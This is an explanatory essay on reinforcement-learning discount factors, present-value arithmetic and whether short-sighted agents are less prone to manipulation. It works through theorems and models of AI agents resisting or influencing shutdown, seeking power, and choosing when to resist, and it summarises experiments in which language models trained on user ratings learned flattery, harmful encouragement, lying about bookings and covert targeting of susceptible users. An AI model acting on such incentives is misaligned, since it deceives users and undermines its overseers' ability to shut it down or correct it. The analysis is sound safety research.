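# Low discount factors and short-sighted reinforcement-learning agents: what present value predicts about manipulation, and where it fails

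## Discount factors and present value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, such as a point for winning a game or for a click on a recommended video. Because an action can affect rewards that arrive much later, the designer has to decide how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Designers usually do this with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Giving up reward now for more later can be worthwhile when γ is near 1, but only the next reward counts when γ is 0. Accountants discount future payments in the same way to work out what a bond or a building is worth today, which they call its present value.

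A program rewarded for people's clicks, ratings or approval may earn more by manipulation, that is, by influencing those people or the scoring process in ways the designer would not endorse. Manipulation is often slow, and the effort comes early and the reward late. One proposal for safer systems is therefore to train them with a low discount factor, so that the late reward counts for too little to justify the early effort. The proposal rests on present-value arithmetic, which long predates machine learning.

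### Agents, rewards and returns

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the basic terms in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent learns and makes decisions, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy based on experience.

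One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery that forces someone to rescue the robot gives a reward of −3. Recharging brings no reward in itself and helps only by letting the robot search safely afterwards. A robot that counted only the next reward would therefore never recharge as long as waiting brought in the occasional can.

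The chapter treats the calculation of reward as external to the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. But the agent acts on its environment and may know a good deal about how its rewards are determined. If the reward depends on a person's rating or on scoring software, the agent can affect that person or software, so manipulation is possible whatever the value of γ.

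Some tasks fall naturally into episodes, runs of steps that end and start afresh, like games of chess. Others go on without limit. In both cases the agent's objective is the return, the total of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the present action, R₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. Since the future is usually uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter uses the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The return is 12 with no discounting (γ = 1), about 9.2 at γ = 0.9, 2 at γ = 0.5, and −1 at γ = 0. If the alternative is doing nothing, for a reward of 0, only the agent with γ = 0 rejects the sequence.

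### The return as a present value

The American economist Irving Fisher, in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), described the value of capital as "simply future income discounted". The interest rate provides the exchange rate between dates. If $100 today trades for $105 a year from now, the rate r is 5 per cent, and a payment due in a year is worth its amount divided by 1.05. A payment due in two years is worth its amount divided by 1.05 twice. For a stream of payments C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, the first of them due at once, the present value is

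PV = C₁ + C₂/(1+r) + C₃/(1+r)² + C₄/(1+r)³ + …

If γ replaces 1/(1+r) and rewards replace payments, the formula for present value matches the return term by term. A discount factor of γ therefore corresponds to a discount rate of r = 1/γ − 1.

Fisher's example of a perpetuity pays $50 a year forever, starting in one year, and has a present value of $1,000 at 5 per cent. The return formula with γ = 1/1.05 gives $1,050 because, by convention, it counts the first payment immediately and in full. Multiplying the return by γ removes the difference. This scales every stream by the same factor, so it never changes which of two streams is worth more.

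Fisher's treatment of costs also applies to reinforcement-learning agents. He treated a future cost as negative income and discounted it like positive income, while sunk costs have no direct influence on value. A scheme in which an agent gives up some reward now to get more later is therefore an investment, and present value is the right test of whether it is worthwhile. Both formulas are also recursive. The return from today equals the next reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow, just as an asset is worth its next payment plus the discounted price at which the owner could then sell it.

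The table converts four values of γ. The half-life is the number of steps of delay that cut a reward's weight by half, ln(½)/ln(γ).

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate r, per step | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Weight left after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 steps | 69 steps | 90% |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 steps | 1 step | 0.1% |
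| 0 | infinite | 1 step | none (no later reward counts) | 0 |

A low discount factor corresponds to a high discount rate, so confusing the two terms can reverse a statement's meaning. Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate", as do De Asis, Bennett and Sutton (2018) in *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning*. This usage is probably where the phrase "discount rate of zero" in some posts on AI alignment comes from. The writers mean γ = 0, which describes an agent that gives later rewards no weight. An economist would take the phrase to mean r = 0, and hence γ = 1, which describes an agent that weighs all rewards equally, however distant.

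Game theory has its own conventions for these terms, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. In *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Renault (2019) calls 1 − γ the "discount factor" and reports that economists call 1/(1+r) the discount rate. In *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) let a discount rate go to 0, which means the players become more and more patient.

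### The effective horizon

A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 the return is 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards of 1, which is why people call ten steps the effective horizon.

Bond investors know the same number as a Macaulay duration, after the economist Frederick Macaulay. Duration is the average wait for an asset's payments, in which each payment counts in proportion to its present value. For a perpetuity that pays 1 at the end of every period, the payment in period k has a present value of γᵏ. The calculation takes three lines:

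Present value: γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

Each present value times its wait: γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)²

Duration, the second divided by the first: 1/(1−γ) = (1+r)/r

The duration is 21 years at 5 per cent and 10 steps at γ = 0.9. The effective horizon is therefore an average delay, and a substantial part of the value comes from rewards after it.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect an agent's choices. At γ = 0.9, where that horizon is ten steps, a reward that arrives ten steps after another still has about 35 per cent of its weight. In a constant stream of rewards, about 35 per cent of the total value comes after the first ten. The weight is still 12 per cent at twenty steps and falls to 1 per cent only at about forty-four. A large enough reward matters even further out. A reward of 1,000 that is fifty steps away is worth slightly more than 5 now, so the agent would still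 give up 5 units of immediate reward to secure it. Raising γ does not make the drop-off at the horizon any sharper, since for values near 1 the weight remaining there is always close to 37 per cent (1/e). Discounting therefore differs from a fixed cutoff, which ignores every reward after a set number of steps.

### Steps and clock time

The discount factor applies per step, and a step has no fixed length. Sutton and Barto note that steps can be arbitrary successive stages of decision making, and their examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps, which is ten seconds if each step lasts a second and ten days if each lasts a day.

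Two systems' discount factors are comparable only if their time steps are the same length. An agent with γ = 0.99 that acts once a second has an effective horizon of 100 seconds. An agent with γ = 0.5 that acts once a day has a horizon of two days, even though its discount factor is much lower. If the step length changes, the designer has to raise γ to the power of the new length divided by the old to keep the same discounting in clock time. A factor of 0.9 per day becomes about 0.9956 per hour. If the designer moves to hourly steps and leaves γ at 0.9, the horizon shrinks from ten days to ten hours.

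For software that deals with people, γ may not correspond to any fixed length of time. If each step is one reply to a user, the time between steps depends on when the user writes back, so the same γ can give a horizon of a few minutes with one user and several weeks with another. Whether γ rules out a slow attempt to change someone's habits then depends on how many steps the change takes, not on how much time it takes.

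### Three reasons for discounting

The oldest reason for discounting is impatience, Fisher's word for the preference for early income over late income. He thought it depended on how much income a person expected and when, and that it could even be negative. He wrote that in winter the owner of a strawberry patch might promise two boxes of next summer's berries for one box today, but make the opposite trade in strawberry season.

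Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937) introduced the fixed discount factor per period to economics. In its model, a person maximises the sum of present and future utility, with future utility reduced by the same proportion for every period of delay. This sum has the same form as the return in reinforcement learning, with utility in place of reward. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, accepts the paper as the foundation of discounted utility theory, but points out that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility and dealt with decisions over time only indirectly.

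Estimates of how impatient people are vary widely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments with a mean discount rate of about 0.33 a year, while macroeconomic models typically use about 0.05. These rates correspond to discount factors of 0.75 and 0.95, and to effective horizons of about four and 21 years.

Some of what looks like impatience may be poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model a perfectly patient decision-maker whose forecasts get noisier the further ahead they reach. The decision-maker sensibly trusts the noisier forecasts less, so distant rewards influence the choice less, just as they would under discounting. Gabaix and Laibson also describe an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys making an abstract choice on a computer acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent per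 second, a rate at which a reward a minute away keeps about a third of one per cent of its value. The same monkeys showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. Trained agents could plausibly show the same effect, so short-sighted behaviour does not prove that an agent's objective is short-sighted, and behaviour that comes from poor prediction may change as prediction improves.

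A constant chance that the process will end gives the same formula, even if the agent is not impatient. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) studied contests in which two players jointly move from state to state, with a non-zero chance at every step that play stops. The game is therefore certain to end after finitely many steps (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). If the chance of stopping after each step is always s, the second reward arrives with probability 1 − s and the third with probability (1 − s)², so the expected total is the discounted return with γ = 1 − s. If no single payoff exceeds M, the expected total cannot exceed M/s, a bound that Kalogiannis (2021) derives in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* by summing the series. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping, γ is 0.9 and the average game lasts ten steps, so on this reading the effective horizon is the expected length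 of play.

For people, the corresponding risk is death. Growiec and Prettner show that a selfish person who faces a constant yearly chance m of dying and a constant yearly chance M of human extinction discounts future utility by a factor of (1 − m)(1 − M) per year. Fisher had earlier given the example of sailors, who spent freely because they always faced the risk of shipwreck. A risk has this effect only if it would end everything. Fisher thought that people who expect to live but are unsure of their future income would save more because of that uncertainty.

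A real chance of stopping and a fixed discount factor create different incentives for an agent that can affect its own survival. In Shapley's games, the chance of stopping depends on the players' moves. An agent that faces such a chance and expects positive rewards gains by reducing that chance, for instance by preventing people from switching the agent off. A fixed γ scales down later rewards by the same factor whatever the agent does, so it adds no such incentive.

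The remaining reason is mathematical convenience. If a task never ends, a policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 per step both have infinite total reward, so their totals cannot be used to rank them. With γ = 0.9, their discounted totals are 10 and 20. *Discounted, Positive, and Noncooperative Stochastic Games* introduces a discount factor for this purpose, in place of Shapley's stopping rule. Any γ below 1 works, so this reason does not favor 0.5 over 0.999. It also does not apply to tasks that are sure to end, for which Sutton and Barto allow γ = 1.

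None of these considerations would lead a designer to choose a very low discount factor for a long-running system. Under the safety proposal, a designer would choose one to change which actions have the highest present value for the agent.

### Where the likeness to finance ends

Fisher described the market interest rate as the price at which present goods trade for future goods, and held that it depends as much on investment opportunities as on impatience. One of his examples of an opportunity is a car manufacturer who gave up a year's production and scrapped much of his machinery to build a new model, because he expected larger returns from it. Anyone with money to invest can compare a project with what the same money would earn elsewhere, and the market rate reflects that comparison. The discount factor γ does not, because the agent's designer simply chooses it.

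People can also move money between dates by borrowing, but an agent cannot move reward this way. Suppose a project costs 100 now and pays a certain 150 in a year. At a market interest rate of 5 per cent, its net present value is about 43. A business owner who values a unit next year at only half a unit today should still accept it, because the owner can borrow about 143 against the coming payment, cover the cost, spend the remaining 43 at once and repay the loan out of the 150. An agent with γ = 0.5 that faces the same figures as rewards cannot borrow against the later reward. It values the project at −100 + 0.5 × 150 = −25 and does better to decline it.

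The safety proposal depends on the agent having no way to exchange later reward for reward now. If something in the environment made that exchange possible, as selling a share lets its owner gain today from a company's expected future profits, a low discount factor would no longer keep the agent from slow projects.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, lowering the discount factor γ changes the best policy only at a limited number of values. This follows from the proof in Renault's tutorial of a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1962. Such a problem has finitely many fixed rules that assign one action to each state, and for any γ one of these rules is optimal. The value of each rule is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the curves of two rules that differ in value can cross only finitely often. Blackwell concluded that a single rule is best for every γ close enough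 to 1, and the same reasoning shows that the best rule stays the same between crossings as γ falls further. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 may therefore remove a manipulative scheme from the best policy or have no effect on it, depending on whether the threshold at which the scheme stops being optimal lies between those values.

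## The discount factor at which manipulation starts to pay

Suppose a program that recommends videos can make a user more dependent on it, at the price of showing less popular videos for now. The program gives up a reward of c at the current step. In return it collects an extra reward of b at every step, starting k steps later and continuing forever. Compared with ordinary recommendations, the scheme has a present value of

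−c + γᵏb + γᵏ⁺¹b + γᵏ⁺²b + … = −c + γᵏb/(1−γ)

A program that maximises discounted reward therefore gains from the scheme when

γᵏb/(1−γ) > c

If the gain starts at least one step after the cost, the left side is 0 at γ = 0 and rises with γ, without limit as γ approaches 1. So for any finite cost c, it equals c at exactly one value of γ, the break-even discount factor. An agent does better to manipulate the user if its γ is above this value, and to leave the user alone if its γ is below it.

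If c = 1 and b = 0.2, then without discounting the scheme breaks even after five steps of extra reward. With discounting and k = 1, the break-even condition is 0.2γ = 1 − γ, which gives γ = 1/1.2, or about 0.83. With k = 10, the condition is 0.2γ¹⁰ = 1 − γ, and solving it numerically gives about 0.92. The table adds two more delays for the same c and b.

| Delay before the gain starts (k) | Break-even discount factor | Matching discount rate, per step | Effective horizon at break-even |
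|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.833 | 20% | 6 steps |
| 5 steps | 0.889 | 12.5% | 9 steps |
| 10 steps | 0.916 | 9.1% | 12 steps |
| 100 steps | 0.978 | 2.2% | 46 steps |

In the last row, the scheme breaks even at an effective horizon of 46 steps, less than half the delay, because rewards beyond that horizon still have some present value.

The third column gives each scheme's internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which its present value is zero. An investor accepts a project if its internal rate of return is higher than the investor's own discount rate. By the same rule, an agent should manipulate when the scheme's internal rate of return exceeds the agent's discount rate, 1/γ − 1. For k = 1, the internal rate of return is b/c, because the agent gives up 1 and then receives 0.2 per step forever.

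When schemes have the same cost and gain, a longer delay means a higher break-even discount factor, so lowering γ removes the slowest schemes first. Cutting γ from 0.95 to 0.9 removes the ten-step scheme, but the one-step scheme remains until γ falls below 0.83. This is the main prediction behind the proposal to train agents with low discount factors, and it depends on the gains being equal. If the ten-step scheme brought in 2 per step instead of 0.2, its break-even discount factor would be about 0.80, so lowering γ would remove the one-step scheme first.

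The prediction also depends on manipulation reducing reward before it increases it. A scheme that brings reward immediately does not require a high γ. Some choices have several thresholds. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) includes an example of a policy that is optimal at a low γ, not at a higher one, and again near 1.

Uncertainty raises the threshold. If the scheme works only with probability q, the expected gain per step is qb. If people have a chance s at each step of discovering the scheme and ending the extra reward, γ(1 − s) replaces γ in the formula, so the chance of discovery acts like the chance of stopping in Shapley's games. A 5 per cent chance of discovery raises the break-even discount factor of the one-step scheme from 0.83 to 0.88. With a 20 per cent chance, the scheme is not worthwhile at any γ. Better monitoring can therefore partly substitute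 for a lower discount factor.

### What a patient agent will pay to influence a shutdown button

An agent can also try to influence the people who might switch it off. This can bring a large gain, because all the reward it could earn later depends on staying in operation. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Interfering with the button usually takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its task. Whether that loss alone is enough to deter the agent depends on its patience, as Thornley's Third Theorem shows.

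The theorem applies to an agent that has already finished training and has preferences over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A number called utility measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. The theorem has five conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else it could choose.
- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.
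- Completeness: the agent can rank any two prospects, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.
- Patience: in the situation in question, the agent would give up an amount e at an earlier step to gain G at a later one. It would also turn down an extra e at the earlier step if taking it meant losing L at the later one.

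Under these conditions, the agent would give up e at the earlier step either to prevent a shutdown at the later step or to cause one. By Completeness, the agent prefers carrying on as usual to shutdown, prefers shutdown, or is indifferent. If it prefers carrying on, then it also prefers giving up e and gaining G to shutdown, by Transitivity, because Patience makes it prefer that sacrifice to carrying on. If it prefers shutdown, Patience makes it prefer carrying on to taking an extra e early and losing L later. By Transitivity, it then prefers shutdown to that trajectory, so it would forgo the extra e to have someone press the button. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

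Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be very useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent to an earlier shutdown if the lost step would have produced no facts. The agent will then give up 50 facts at the first step so that it can prevent a shutdown at the second and find 101 there.

An agent that discounts by γ per step would give up at most γᵈG units of utility now to gain G units d steps later. This is the earlier break-even condition with a single later gain instead of a stream. To gain 101 facts one step later, the agent would sacrifice up to 90 facts now at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.1. Thornley also concludes, without assuming any particular form of discounting, that a more patient agent will accept a larger sacrifice to influence the button.

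Thornley suggests that developers could train impatient agents by giving less reward for facts discovered later, and calls this approach promising. But even a slightly patient agent will sometimes make sacrifices to influence the button, and impatience also makes an agent pass up useful investments. Thornley's key question is whether people can make interference require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. The designer chooses γ, but the required sacrifice depends on the situation and on what the agent can think of. An agent that finds a way to interfere with little sacrifice may find it worthwhile even at a low γ.

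Developers could also try training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. In the break-even formula, this aversion would be part of the cost c. Thornley doubts that developers could make it general or strong enough. An agent trained not to block access to the button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. And if a new opportunity were valuable enough, the agent might interfere despite its aversion. A patient agent needs a stronger aversion than an impatient one because it gives more weight to later gains.

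### The discount factor in theorems about power

Thornley's theorem takes the agent's preferences as given. Other theorems concern how many possible goals would give an agent reason to stay in operation and keep its options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a state as what the best policy can earn from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. The definition excludes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

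The paper then compares actions by shuffling rewards among states. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal in at least as many of these shuffled versions as the alternative is. In some results, the action that keeps more options open does at least as well by this measure at every γ from 0 to 1, provided that its possible futures include a copy of the alternative's. If it also offers extra options that matter for some goals, it does strictly better at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, neither direction in the paper's main example has an edge if every state's reward comes from the same distribution.

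In these environments, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 does not remove the tendency to keep options open. This is consistent with the break-even formula, because when the rewards are shuffled, an agent on average gives up no immediate reward by taking the path with more options, so any positive γ is enough. The theorem does not measure how much reward an agent would sacrifice for more options, which, according to the formula, depends on γ.

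In the paper's worked example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Neither number depends on γ, but the power of a third state does. In that state, the agent can stay put or can visit another state only every other step. Its power falls from about 2/3 when γ is near 0 to about 0.58 when γ is near 1, because a far-sighted agent cares about where it can stay. More generally, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) finds that the discount factor affects which actions count as seeking power, and that short-sighted agents tend to gather power they can use soon.

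Turner and colleagues concede that few environments have the symmetries these results require. Their result on shutdown applies much more widely, but they prove it only for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, the limiting case of γ = 1. Such an agent ignores temporary losses, so a one-off penalty cannot deter it. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most ways of shuffling the rewards produce a reward function that favours staying alive.

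The proven results are weaker for values of γ slightly below 1. An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but the theorem does not specify how close. It is only a conjecture that optimal policies for γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. These results do not give a designer a value of γ below which shutdown avoidance stops.

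*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) comes closer to giving such a value. It assumes that training gives the agent a goal, modelled as a reward function, and that all reward functions that fit the agent's training behaviour are equally likely. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or move to other states it never saw in training. It collects the reward for the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly.

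Suppose a goal favours shutdown. Swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can revisit gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The new goal favours avoiding shutdown if the agent's visits to that state, each discounted by γ per step of delay, add up to more than 1. If the agent can reach the state k steps later than it could shut down, and can then stay there, the discounted visits add up to γᵏ/(1−γ). The condition is therefore the break-even condition with b equal to c, which holds for every positive γ if k is 0, for γ above 0.5 if k is 1, and for γ above about 0.835 if k is 10.

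If n states meet the condition, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach one candidate state immediately and nine more after a ten-step delay. At γ = 0.9 all ten meet the condition, so the share is at least 10/11, or 91 per cent. At γ = 0.5 only the nearest one does, and the lower bound drops to one half. As in the video example, a lower γ rules out the distant opportunities first. But the true share need not fall when the bound does. The proof also assumes that rewards are non-negative, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

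### A model of resistance to shutdown

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent's choice between accepting human control and ending it permanently, to find how much the agent would give up to avoid the risk of shutdown. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with a very wide range of abilities. The agent earns the same reward at every step, which can be set to 1. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p after each step. If it resists, it loses C and earns no reward at that step, then earns 1 at every later step with no risk of shutdown.

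For a cooperating agent, the survival chance 1 − p again multiplies γ, so the two present values are

Cooperate: 1 + γ(1−p) + γ²(1−p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1−p))

Resist: −C + γ + γ² + … = −C + γ/(1−γ)

The agent does better by resisting if C is below γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−p)). With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this limit is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would sacrifice up to about 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk per step. The table gives the limit for other discount factors at the same risk.

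| Discount factor γ | Value of resisting, before the cost C | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 999 | 91.0 | 908 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 16.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.2 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | none |

The limit falls so steeply because resistance works immediately, but its benefit builds slowly. Resistance gains the agent a later step's reward only if people would otherwise have shut it down by then. With p = 0.01, the expected gain is 1 per cent of a step's reward at the next step, about 10 per cent after ten steps and half after 69. A greater risk of shutdown makes resistance more attractive. With p = 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up as much as 3.74 in reward to resist.

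If the agent gives up no reward by resisting (C = 0), setting the two values equal gives the equation (1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0. Its only solution below 1 is Saklakov's threshold, γ = (1−√p)/(1−p). This simplifies to γ = 1/(1+√p), so the break-even discount rate is √p. For p = 0.01, the rate is 10 per cent per step and γ is about 0.91.

The algebra is correct, but the figure of 0.91 depends on the assumption that an agent loses its reward for the step in which it resists, even when C is 0. If the agent could resist and still earn its usual reward, the limit for a patient agent (γ = 0.99) would rise only slightly, from 48.75 to 49.75, but resistance at C = 0 would be worthwhile at every positive γ. A designer should therefore not treat 0.91 as a generally safe value.

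Saklakov also assumes that resistance always succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability q and that failure leads to immediate shutdown. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the largest reward penalty at which resistance is still worthwhile becomes 99q − 50.25. This falls to about 24 at q = 0.75 and to zero at about q = 0.51, so an agent this patient that expected to fail half the time would do better to cooperate, even if resistance carried no reward penalty.

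The model also holds p and C fixed, so waiting does not improve the agent's position, and its choice is to resist now or never. An agent that expected to become more capable might prefer to wait until resistance had a smaller downside or was more likely to succeed. People may also respond to what they expect the agent to do. Saklakov treats this as a game in which people either trust the agent or shut it down first. Trust can be stable only if the agent would be worse off resisting. A low discount factor could therefore help prevent conflict, but only if people knew the agent had one.

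Saklakov's first proposition is that, for almost all reward functions, an agent whose goals include no penalty for taking control will do so at some point. This goes further than the paper's own formulas allow, since under its thresholds an agent never resists if its γ is too low or the cost is too high. Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues for the proposition, but their result covers only a majority of the shuffled versions of a reward function, and their shutdown result applies only to agents that maximise average reward.

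*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026), a reply to Saklakov, argues that patience can also favour cooperation. It imagines an AI system that gradually builds its own industry in space. Early on, the system needs supplies from Earth, so a conflict would harm its interests and delay its plans. As it became less dependent on Earth, people would find it harder to shut down, and p would fall without a conflict. A far-sighted agent might therefore cooperate for longer than an impatient one. The argument is qualitative and doesn't estimate the size of this effect. Even if it is right, the patient agent still eventually escapes human control, and a low discount factor would make this slower route less attractive.

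### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes several premises of these theorems, including Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. Under that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino snake, because it has never seen one. Thorstad argues that current AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. If so, the share of agents that avoid shutdown could be well below n/(n+1). The objection does not affect the calculation of discounted visits. For any given goal, a higher γ still makes a state the agent can return to more valuable relative to shutdown.

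Thorstad criticizes Thornley's First Theorem, under which agents that prefer the shutdown button to remain unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the agent does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation, because the request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to comply, much as a dog may drop food it would rather eat when its owner tells it to.

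The Third Theorem does not rely on the premise that Thorstad attacks, and Thorstad chooses not to challenge Transitivity or Option Set Independence, which both theorems require. The reply still affects how the Third Theorem applies. If an agent dislikes defying a request, that dislike can further reduce the utility of resisting, and the agent resists only if it would accept this loss too. If the request makes the agent prefer shutdown, the theorem implies that a more patient agent would give up more to bring it about. Thorstad sees no general objection to an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

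A patient agent can avoid the Third Theorem's conclusion by violating Completeness. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. In one of Thorstad's examples, a simulated game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but an agent trained in this way chooses at random between the short game and the long one. Thorstad objects that adding coins to the long game can make the number it misses arbitrarily large. This is a drawback, but it does not count against the link between an agent's patience and how much it will give up to manipulate.

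Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to using Turner and colleagues' results to argue that AI could disempower humanity. One is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown and do not establish the much stronger claim that agents would seek control over people. Another is that a designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent might count sheep forever. By the same counting method, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. If this seems implausible because a capable agent would treat all those states alike, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour in the original case too.

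The remaining objection is that results about shuffled rewards reveal little about the agent actually trained. Shuffling a decent person's values might produce someone who would rather rob an old lady than help her across the street, but that doesn't show that the person could easily have turned out that way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports part of this criticism by arguing that theorems that need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But it also argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour if agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

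Thorstad's objections concern which goals agents are likely to have and what follows from those goals. In the break-even formula, these determine whether b is positive and how large it is. If b is zero or negative, as it would be for an agent that wanted to comply, patience gives the agent no reason to resist. If b is positive and arrives after the agent has given up some reward to get it, the most reward the agent will give up still rises with γ. This follows from the arithmetic, whatever goals training tends to produce. If Thorstad is right, however, fewer agents will have goals that make b positive, and it is harder to justify giving up useful long-term behaviour for the protection of a low discount factor.

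## When a lower discount factor leaves manipulation in place or adds to it

The break-even condition describes an agent that gives up reward first and then collects a steady gain, so lowering γ can only make that kind of manipulation less attractive. But flattery can bring reward at once, and a lie may cause trouble long after it has brought its reward. It is useful to check γ = 0 first, because a scheme that raises the current reward is worthwhile even there, and a low γ cannot be relied on to remove it.

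### Manipulation that pays at once

Suppose users rate each of an assistant's replies, and someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply would get 6 out of 10 and a flattering one 8. If the choice has no effect on later ratings, the present value of flattery is 2 points higher at every value of γ. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, so a longer horizon gives it more opportunities to manipulate. But they also expect that a system that can influence people with little effort will often have an incentive to do so. A low γ reduces the incentive to addict users slowly, but not the incentive to use low-effort influence that is rewarded immediately.

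Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when language models learn from users' ratings. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model from Meta. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They stopped when ratings no longer rose.

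| Setting | Conversation length | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 turn | Encourage users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent |
| Political questions | 1 turn | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
| Help with bookings | 2 turns | Claim that a failed booking had gone through, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 2 turns | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user was more likely to go ahead |

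The one-turn conversations contain a single reward, so the objective is the same at γ = 0 as at γ = 1. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. In the risky-action setting, however, part of the gain comes a turn later, because simulated users who took the action had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. Setting γ to 0 would remove that part of the incentive.

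In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and give it to them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. It learned to do this even when the only difference between the two groups was a preference for red or blue, so the cue did not have to be a sign of weakness. The model does not have to give up reward early to target users this way, because the cue is already in the conversation and the reply is rated immediately.

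Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

Their experiments provide less evidence about how much a longer horizon would add. Training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two, but the training was unstable. Williams and colleagues blame their optimisation method, and expect manipulation over long horizons to become more effective as methods improve.

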